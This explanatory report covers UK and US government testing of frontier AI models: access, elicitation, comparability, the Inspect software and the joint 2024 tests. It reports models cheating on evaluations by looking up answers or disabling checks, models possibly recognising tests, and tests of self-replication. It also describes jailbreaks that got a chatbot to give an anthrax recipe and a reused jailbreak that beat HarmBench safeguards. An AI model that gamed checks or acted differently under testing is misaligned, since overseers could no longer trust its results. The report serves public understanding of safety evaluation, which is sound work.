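# How governments test frontier AI models: capacity, comparable results and learning from one round to the next

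## What it takes for a government to test a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best available at the time. Since late 2023, several governments have run public bodies that test these models for dangerous abilities, mainly the ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before the model's public release.

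Government testing of frontier models dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies on 2 November 2023. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they accepted that governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. Governments said only that they would "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and no company took on a duty to hand over a model.

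The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for a state to test frontier models itself: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and tests that touch national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Only the second reason calls for a public body, because the lack of a standard would justify private auditors just as well.

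The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The American institute was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is best known as CAISI, though its initials have been CAISSI since autumn 2026. In November 2024, the UK and US institutes joined bodies from eight other members, including the EU, in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

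Three questions apply to everything these bodies have done since: whether the public body could carry out the test, whether anyone could compare its results across developers and evaluators, and whether later rounds used lessons from earlier ones. A round is one completed cycle of testing whose methods and results can inform the next. The answers to the three questions can differ, since a body with excellent staff may still produce numbers that nobody can compare with last year's.

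### One test from start to finish

To test a frontier model, a government needs skilled staff, computing power, secure premises, access to the model, authority to ask for that access, and freedom to publish.

To test a frontier model, a government first needs access to it. Developers in the UK and the US grant access voluntarily, whereas the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers under the EU AI Act. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) outlines voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release and continue assessing them afterwards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and participation by evaluators from other parts of government. CAISI's 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S.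 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant deep access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator without the power to require access depends on the developer's cooperation, however good its science.

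The evaluator must also choose which models to test. UK AISI wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it could not evaluate every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. The institute acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, that training compute is a rough guide to ability and can miss a dangerous system.

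Evaluators also need access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see a few internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of an answer. White-box access lets the evaluator see the whole system and retrain it.

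Customer access is poorly suited to testing for dangerous abilities, because when a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it could. UK AISI therefore wanted a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted a way to switch safeguards off, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), and regular talks with the developer's own testers about their internal results. NIST reported that developers frequently provided CAISI with models whose safeguards had been reduced or removed.

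Anyone who holds a frontier model is a potential target for theft. AISI gave each main company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name, limited staff access to what each role required, and regularly staged mock break-ins against its own systems.

Time may be the scarcest input. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under a schedule AISI had drawn up in its first year, light, automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard test, with manual work and some probing by experts, would take one to two weeks, and the deepest kind several weeks. On that schedule, less than a week is enough time to run the light tests but not to write them up properly. The remedy is to prepare in advance, as AISI did when it designed its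 experiments and even drafted the report before it began work on the model, a practice close to what other sciences call preregistration.

Much of that preparation goes into deciding what to look for. Evaluators start from a risk model, which is a detailed account of how an ability could lead to harm. For example, they ask which step of an attack on critical infrastructure the model would make easier, and for what sort of attacker. Governments have an advantage here because intelligence agencies and police know things about attackers that companies don't. Since a government can't test the harm directly, it has to find a safe substitute and show that results on the substitute correspond to the real harm.

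There are two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, often with refusals reduced, and a safeguard test measures how well its protections against misuse hold. In early work, Britain's AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With the company Faculty AI, it also got past a model's safeguards, immediately with basic prompting and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. Neither test can replace the other, because how much a model knows does not determine how reliably it refuses.

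Test formats range from written questions to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Slower methods include red-teaming, in which experts probe the model, and uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. AISI estimated that building its test suites took thousands of hours of work.

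Once the model arrives, staff turn to elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability by choosing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Too little effort can hide an ability, and tuning the prompts on questions that are later scored can inflate the result. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network's guidance for outside evaluators, suggests as a rule of thumb using two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run.

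Scoring requires human review. The main statistic in UK pre-deployment tests has been the pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Somebody also has to read the logs, because a pass rate doesn't show how the model solved a task. Models sometimes look up the answer online or disable the check they were supposed to satisfy, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Where answers are open-ended, an automated grader (a language model used to score another model's answers or actions) applies a marking scheme written by experts, and the evaluator has to check a sample of its marks against human ones.

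The score also needs an error bar. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

The report then goes out in more than one version. The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. The public version should omit material such as weapons-related questions and methods of breaking safeguards. Evaluators also need held-out tests, whose questions they keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. These are sound reasons to withhold information, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell when an evaluator is withholding it without a good reason.

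After a test, the developer may repair a safeguard, delay a release or do nothing. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes findings that help strengthen safeguards and inform companies' decisions about deployment. But AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any model safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. A worrying result from AISI gives a minister a warning and a better basis for policy, but the minister would need some other power to stop the release.

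### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the run may have ended too early. Every test has a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. AISI measures a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed one of these ranges, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

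For narrower hacking tasks, the institute estimated the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If the success rate is still rising at the token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model can also fail a test by chance. One that solves a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. Refusals, an unsuitable prompt, a bug in the test software or a badly configured copy of the model can all look like inability in a table of results.

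Failures can still be informative. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget, so a low score there deserves more trust. Such a plateau still needs checking, though. According to the UK AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can produce one artificially.

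A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test can still confirm that a model has an ability, but it cannot show which of the best models has more of it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so a transcript with no mention of testing does not show that the model was unaware of it.

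### What has to stay the same

Comparability is the property of two results that differ because the models differ, not because the tests did. Seven things need to hold constant:

- the task version, since a repaired or hardened task is a new task;
- the harness, which is the software around a model in a test: its tools, memory, instructions and limits;
- the token budget;
- the number of attempts (a model with a 10% chance per try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries);
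- the safeguard setting, on or off;
- the scoring rule, including the automated grader and any credit for partial success;
- the model version. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it was the newer that became the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, as McFadyen and colleagues record.

There is a dispute about how strictly to apply this list. NAAIMES holds that scoring must always be the same but that prompts and settings need not be. If the aim is to learn the most a model can do, a prompt that works well for one company's model but poorly for another's will understate what the second can do. But if staff tailor the prompts and settings to each model, the score partly measures how much effort they put in. Publishing two scores for each model, one under identical conditions and one after tailoring, would address both problems, but evaluators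 rarely have time to do this.

Even careful testers cannot always hold conditions equal across developers. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models from each of two developers with the same harness, prompts and token budgets, and five attempts per task under each condition. But they had to use each company's own setting for how long a model reasons, "xhigh" for Anthropic and "high" for OpenAI, and these may not mean the same amount of reasoning. They also caution against comparing their scores on the public tests with published ones, because they used subsets of the tasks and larger budgets.

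The main threats to a fair comparison depend on what is being compared. When one evaluator compares models from different developers, the obvious risk is unequal access. If one company removes its safeguards and another leaves them on, the gap in scores reflects refusals as well as ability. When two evaluators test the same model, the comparison is more vulnerable to differences in harness and grading, and even in where the model runs, since NAAIMES notes that hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A comparison of successive models on the same test fails when the test saturates or when someone raises the token budget partway through the series.

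Official guidance on all this is new. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The Network's guidance of July 2026 does not cover safeguard tests or tests of models acting as agents with tools, though it says many of its practices apply to agents. Governments rely most heavily on agent tests to assess cyber risk. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the Network's next guidance.

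### How to tell whether an evaluator has learned

Every institute claims to improve its methods. Four signs let an outsider judge the claim:

1. The evaluator recorded a flaw.
2. It changed the next test.
3. It re-ran old models, or linked their scores to the new scale, so that the trend survived the change.
4. Someone outside could check.

The third is the easiest to skip, because re-running last year's models costs money and produces nothing new to report. Without it, results from an improved test can't be compared with those from earlier rounds.

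UK AISI's work on token budgets shows most of these signs. In March 2026 the institute published evidence that modest budgets understated what models could do in cyber tasks. It has since begun testing at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks. It also estimated the trend for the past year's models at both the old budget and a larger one. Progress was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the earlier trend was slower partly because of how the test was run.

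Outsiders can only partly check these tests. Anyone can read the method and the argument in McFadyen and colleagues' paper, but outsiders cannot repeat a test whose tasks are secret, and AISI has kept details of its methods confidential since its first months so that developers cannot game them. The Canadian institute's answer is to share sensitive material with trusted bodies such as the Network's other members. That would let another government repeat the test, but the public would still have to take both governments' word for the result.

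## How the UK AI Security Institute was built

The institute began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. That spring the government put an initial £100 million into a new unit, soon called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

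Testing models takes researchers, and AISI hired 23 of them between October 2023 and February 2024. By then it had also recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and begun testing models before release. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff and more than 30 advanced models tested. A New York Times article from May 2026, also published in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the whole workforce at roughly 100. The two counts can't both be exact, because the institute also employs policy and operations staff, but they are similar in scale.

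The government renamed the institute in February 2025 and gave it a national security remit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the new remit dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected. By July the institute was advertising for specialists in AI-assisted cybercrime.

The change probably affected the testing less than the new name suggests, because cyberattacks and weapons had been central to it from the start. The new remit also went beyond malicious users. Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, told Parliament in a letter that ministers also had to consider risks from the models themselves. The institute's home page still features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

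### Hiring outside the usual rules

By law, the British civil service recruits through fair and open competition, which is slower than the hiring that the specialists the institute wanted were used to. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these specialists expect to start a job about a week after applying.

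The Commission regulates civil service hiring, and section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets it exempt a post from competition where the needs of the service justify it. The department argued in 2024 that the team had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission and the institute then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without competition, provided the jobs were of an agreed type and candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported back on how it used the approvals. As the Commission's confidence grew, it widened the pilot, raised the department's allowance of exemptions and made the same arrangement with other organisations. It also publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts.

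The Commission calls the pilot a success, but it helped design the scheme and does not say how many people the institute hired this way or how many have stayed. Keeping them may be harder than hiring them. In a parliamentary answer, *Civil Servants*, Gould (2025) said that specialists appointed without competition to meet an urgent need can stay for at most two years. Anyone who joined on those terms in 2024 would have had to win the job in open competition in 2026 or leave. An evaluator that loses its testers every two years also loses much of what they learned about running the tests, unless they wrote it down.

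The institute also pays well by civil service standards. Its advert for a *Chief Research Officer* offers £230,000 to £240,000 a year, and its advert for a *Director AISI* offers £100,000 to £162,500. The head of research would therefore earn at least £67,500 more than the director, which is sensible if researchers are the hardest people to recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute attracts top technical people even though it still pays less than the private sector.

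The institute's leadership has turned over quickly. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the director, wrote that he had joined a few months before. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, and by the end of November he and Nate Burnikell were both signing as directors.

### Money and computing power

Published figures for the institute's budget differ. AISI tells job applicants that it has £66 million per financial year. DSIT's annual report lists £240 million for the institute in a four-year research budget starting in April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. The New York Times gave a total of £360 million without saying what period it covered. On any of these figures, the UK spends far more than the US, whose testing centre gets about one-eighth as much a year, according to an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at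 an AI tipping point*.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual budget update, the government announced a further £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, linked the money to recent security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The package also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which is to use AI to detect and track biological threats.

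The extra £120 million is half the four-year sum in DSIT's annual report. Spread over the same four years, it would raise the institute's income from £60 million to £90 million a year, but AFP's report gives no timetable, so the yearly figure is only a rough guide to the size of the increase.

The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These include a planned exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of national machines for researchers. In July 2025, DSIT opened Isambard-AI, one of the largest British machines, in Bristol. It has also committed £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold.

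This helps less with the most advanced models than one might expect from the sums involved. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep their models on their own servers, so the institute tests them over a connection that the developer controls. The institute's own computing power is most useful for models that anyone can download. It has tested several of these and found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

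### Inspect, the software behind the tests

The institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and made it free and open source in May 2024. Inspect divides a test into parts that a team can change separately.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the test starts with a dataset, which is a list of samples. Each sample pairs an input with a target. The input is the instructions and the files that set up the computer to be attacked, and the target is the hidden string the model must find.

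The next component is the solver, the procedure that takes the model from the input to an answer. For a written question, the solver might send a single prompt and collect the reply. For the hacking exercise, it gives the model a command line on an isolated computer, runs each command the model writes and returns the result, repeating this until the model submits an answer or reaches its token budget.

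The scorer then compares the answer with the target. It can simply check for an exact match if the target is a hidden string, but a long answer about laboratory technique needs an automated grader with a marking scheme.

Finally, Inspect writes a log file containing the model's name, the settings, every message and command, the number of tokens used and the score for each sample.

If two institutes test the same model on the same exercise and get different scores, they can compare their logs to look for where the runs diverged. One run may have stopped at a lower token budget, or one copy of the model may have refused the first instruction. The institutes can also swap solvers (the tools and prompts around the model) while keeping the dataset and scorer fixed. If the gap closes, the solvers caused it.

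Logs also let an evaluator correct its earlier scores. If it finds that its automated grader was too generous, it can regrade last year's logs with a better one instead of rerunning last year's models, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn them. Regrading keeps scores comparable over time when the grader changes, but not when the tasks or the token budget change, because the old logs don't show what the old models would have done under the new conditions.

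Only people who have a test can repeat it with Inspect. Evaluators keep their weapons questions and best cyber exercises secret, and the logs from those tests contain the secret material. Two teams that use Inspect may still choose different budgets and numbers of attempts, in which case sharing the tool does not make their scores more comparable. A fault in a shared scorer also produces the same wrong answer at every institute that uses it, so their agreement looks like confirmation.

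Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US, and they want the government to make it the industry standard. That would give British companies a local pool of people trained on it and lower the start-up costs of new testing firms. Outsiders can examine Inspect more easily than the rest of the institute's work because anyone can read its code.

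### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute published its results piecemeal for its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across all of that testing. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the report aggregates results from over 30 models, including some open-source ones, and most are general-purpose language models. The results cover cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the abilities a model would need to evade human control.

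Its headline finding was that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to another machine, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These were controlled tests, and Computer Weekly noted that no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain malicious requests, one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other's. Safeguards varied from model to model, but the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried.

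The report doesn't name the models behind its trends or publish the tasks. There is a decent reason for this, since a ranking of safeguards would show attackers which chatbot to try first, but readers lose much of what they would want to know. If the two models in the fortyfold comparison came from one company, the figure suggests that the company improved its defences in half a year. If they came from two companies, it might show only that one takes more care than the other. A hospital or bank choosing between models can't tell from the report which ones have much weaker safeguards than others.

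So readers can compare the direction and rough speed of the trends with those from private evaluators that name the models they test, but they can't recalculate the figures. This limit matters because the headline figure changed quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The newer models may account for all of the difference, but the institute's work on token budgets shows that the measured speed also depends on how much text a model is allowed to use. Readers can't separate the two effects from the report alone.

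Computer Weekly also noted that the institute was careful not to present the report as policy recommendations, and that it hopes this will be the first of many. To be useful additions, later editions will need to describe their methods in enough detail for readers to tell whether results changed because of the models or the tests.

### What the tests have changed

The government says the institute makes products safer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims that the institute is already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) credits the institute's testing with finding "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number at dozens, but they link to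 DSIT's annual report, so the figure still comes from the department.

A New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies try to fix what the team finds and report back.

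That article is good evidence that the institute finds real faults, but its only evidence that they were fixed is Davies' account. The developers' own publications provide some more. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that the institute's testers had found in their safeguards and changes the companies had made in response. These admissions deserve some weight, since companies don't usually like to advertise their faults. Still, a company chooses which faults to describe and tends to describe them after fixing them. The public record therefore shows the institute's successes better than the cases in which a developer heard its advice and released the model anyway.

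The effect within government is easier to trace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the US with access to it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) carried the government's announcement of the letter, which cited the institute's analysis of Mythos. Ministers therefore issued a public warning based on their own experts' tests at most about a fortnight after the model was announced.

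The UK government also says that findings go to national security agencies and foreign partners. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

DSIT doesn't publish a measure of whether any of this works. Its annual report places the institute under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator is the percentage of adults who have recently come across potentially harmful content online. The rest of the institute's entry lists models tested, a report published and agreements signed. None of the department's ten principal risks in March 2026 covered losing access to the models, though the institute lost that access for a time six months later.

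### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent piece of advice so far is a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee the next day. Their central judgement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, was that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they believed this but remained highly uncertain.

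They gave two main reasons. The first was that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The second was that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

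The claim about safety techniques is easier to defend, since a developer that disagrees can answer it by producing the evidence. The claim about self-improvement depends heavily on what happens inside the companies. The institute can see more of that than almost any other outsider, so readers have to rely on its judgement. The fast-rising cyber scores that ITPro reported alongside the warning don't by themselves show that human oversight will fail to keep up. Showing that would also require a forecast of how oversight will improve, which is presumably why the directors hedged.

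Burnham asked for the letter to be published and acted on it at once. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by him, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and to offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham was gentler with the companies, asking them to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

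### Advice without the power to compel

One criticism of the institute is that companies may ignore it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could make them hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to hold back new models from the institute, and its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, lapsed for 17 days. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain shouldn't need the companies' permission to look inside their systems and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

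Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has answered that the goal is public safety and that it would be a mistake to obsess over the mechanism. In ITPro's *Reports*, he said that the government would consider compulsory testing if it came to think regulation would help, and that only the US shared Britain's access to models before release. He has a point about results, since a voluntary arrangement gave the institute access to Mythos when no other foreign government had it. But his argument depends on companies continuing to grant access. If the government waits for voluntary testing to fail before it legislates, it will have no tests until the law is in place.

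The other worry is that the institute's closeness to the companies makes it go easy on them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute needs developers to keep sharing their models, employs former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Under those conditions, even officials acting in good faith might well prefer to criticise a company privately rather than publicly, and might not notice that they do.

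Its defenders can point to its public criticism of the industry, which a captured agency would not usually make. It reports finding serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, and the November letter to the prime minister said that the industry's safety techniques may not be good enough. It is also hard to see who other than former company staff could do the work. Sunak argues that the institute is itself the remedy for cosiness, because without it the companies would "mark their own homework".

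These replies are strong evidence that the institute doesn't hide bad news about the industry as a whole, but weaker evidence about how it treats individual companies. The institute will name a model when it reports on ability, as it did with Mythos, but this does the developer little harm and may even flatter it. When it reports on safeguards, it mostly describes the field in general. Withholding the name of the chatbot with the weakest safeguards protects the public from attackers and also spares the company embarrassment, so an outsider can't tell which of these is the institute's motive.

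Parliament is in the best position to find out, but it has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week. The committee could reasonably ask for a yearly count, company by company, of the faults the institute reported and the faults the company fixed before release. Such a count would be of very little use to an attacker if it were published after the repairs and without technical detail.

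## The first joint UK and US tests before release, 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published detailed test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. For one of the models, the results included how easily attackers could get past its safeguards. CAISI appears in both reports under its earlier name, US AISI.

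CAISI got access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 29 August 2024 in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements set up a framework for CAISI to receive major new models before and after release, and CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI on feedback to the companies. UK AISI had already tested the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and shared the results with the Americans. A forum post about that model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, includes a guess that UK AISI's access had been as shallow as possible, based only on the fact that Anthropic hadn't mentioned anything deeper.

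Both joint reports refer to a limited testing period before release, but neither gives the number of days. The August agreement came less than eight weeks before the release of the upgraded Sonnet, so CAISI probably had the model for less than eight weeks. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on practice tasks, checked the results for faults that were limiting the model's performance, and fixed the prompts and software before running the full set. Both developers saw initial findings before release. The Sonnet report came out four weeks after the model's release. Going by the date on AISI's list of posts, the o1 report came out 13 days after that model's release.

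### Four domains and two sets of tasks

The Sonnet report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation, but each ran its own tests.

In biology, CAISI gave Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory skills that PhD-level biologists have also taken. With some standard biology software, Sonnet slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did much worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. UK AISI kept its own biology results private (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024).

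*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the biology and safeguard results both raised alarming questions about AI safety. The biology results can't support that claim, because CAISI had tested the model only on ordinary research tasks. A good score on those tasks shows that the model is useful in a laboratory but doesn't show that it would help somebody build a weapon.

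UK AISI tested hacking with 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 32 of them private, and had experts rate their difficulty. On the 29 tasks suited to a technical person with no security training, Sonnet solved 90% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 82% for the June version. On 14 tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the June version. CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5% of these in ten attempts, slightly less than the best reference model, which solved 35%.

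UK staff also tried helping the model with three hacking tasks it couldn't do alone, by giving hints or correcting its steps. It found some of the weaknesses it was meant to exploit but still couldn't finish any of the tasks. This test was useful because real attackers would work with a model rather than leave it alone with a one-line prompt.

To test software and AI development, CAISI used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, in which a model tries to improve a machine-learning system. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% equals the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%. On UK AISI's own tasks, it succeeded 66% of the time in software engineering and 47% of the time in general reasoning.

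### What a reader could conclude from both sets

The UK institute reported a hacking score of 90% and the US institute 32.5%, for the same model with the same number of attempts. The difference comes mostly from the tasks. The UK score covers only the easiest of its tiers, whereas the US score comes from Cybench, whose hardest task took the first human team almost 25 hours. The harnesses were similar, since both institutes ran the model in the same kind of simple command loop. Neither institute published results from running the other's hacking tasks, so one score can't be converted into the other.

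Readers could still compare how the two institutes ranked the models. Both found the upgraded Sonnet about as good at hacking as the June version, or slightly better. Even this ranking needs care, because the gap between 36% and 29% on the apprentice tasks is a single task out of 14. Comparisons with OpenAI's models were even less reliable, since staff had tuned their prompts and tools mainly on the two versions of Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI warned that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

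The institutes came closest to repeating each other's work when they tested safeguards. UK AISI had developed a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, against the June Sonnet. Both institutes used it on the upgraded model, with harmful requests from the same three categories of a public collection called HarmBench. UK AISI's automated grader marked each answer yes or no and found that the model complied 78% of the time. Within five attempts, it complied with 98% of the requests. CAISI's grader rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and at least half scored 4 or 5. The different scales prevent a direct numerical comparison, but both results show that a jailbreak built for the June model still worked on its successor without any retuning.

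The graders' scores are not fully reliable. For each combination of model, requests and attack, UK staff read at least 80 of the answers that the grader marked as compliant, and agreed with it more than 90% of the time. CAISI compared its grader's scores with staff ratings of 50 answers, and the two matched exactly on 32 and came within one point on 47. However, staff had adjusted the grader to fit those same 50 answers, so it probably did worse on new ones.

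### The o1 test as a second round

The December report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers three of the four domains. It leaves out safeguards, possibly because the institutes received an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. This early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added ways to recover from errors before running the full tests. They then found more faults and ran everything again.

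They also rescored the upgraded Sonnet, so readers can see how much the tests changed between the two rounds.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November report | Upgraded Sonnet, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CAISI), solved in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert (UK AISI), solved in ten attempts | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Hacking, apprentice (UK AISI), solved in ten attempts | 36% | 46% | 46% or 36% |
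| MLAgentBench (CAISI), average score | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI), average success | 66% | 67% | 50% |

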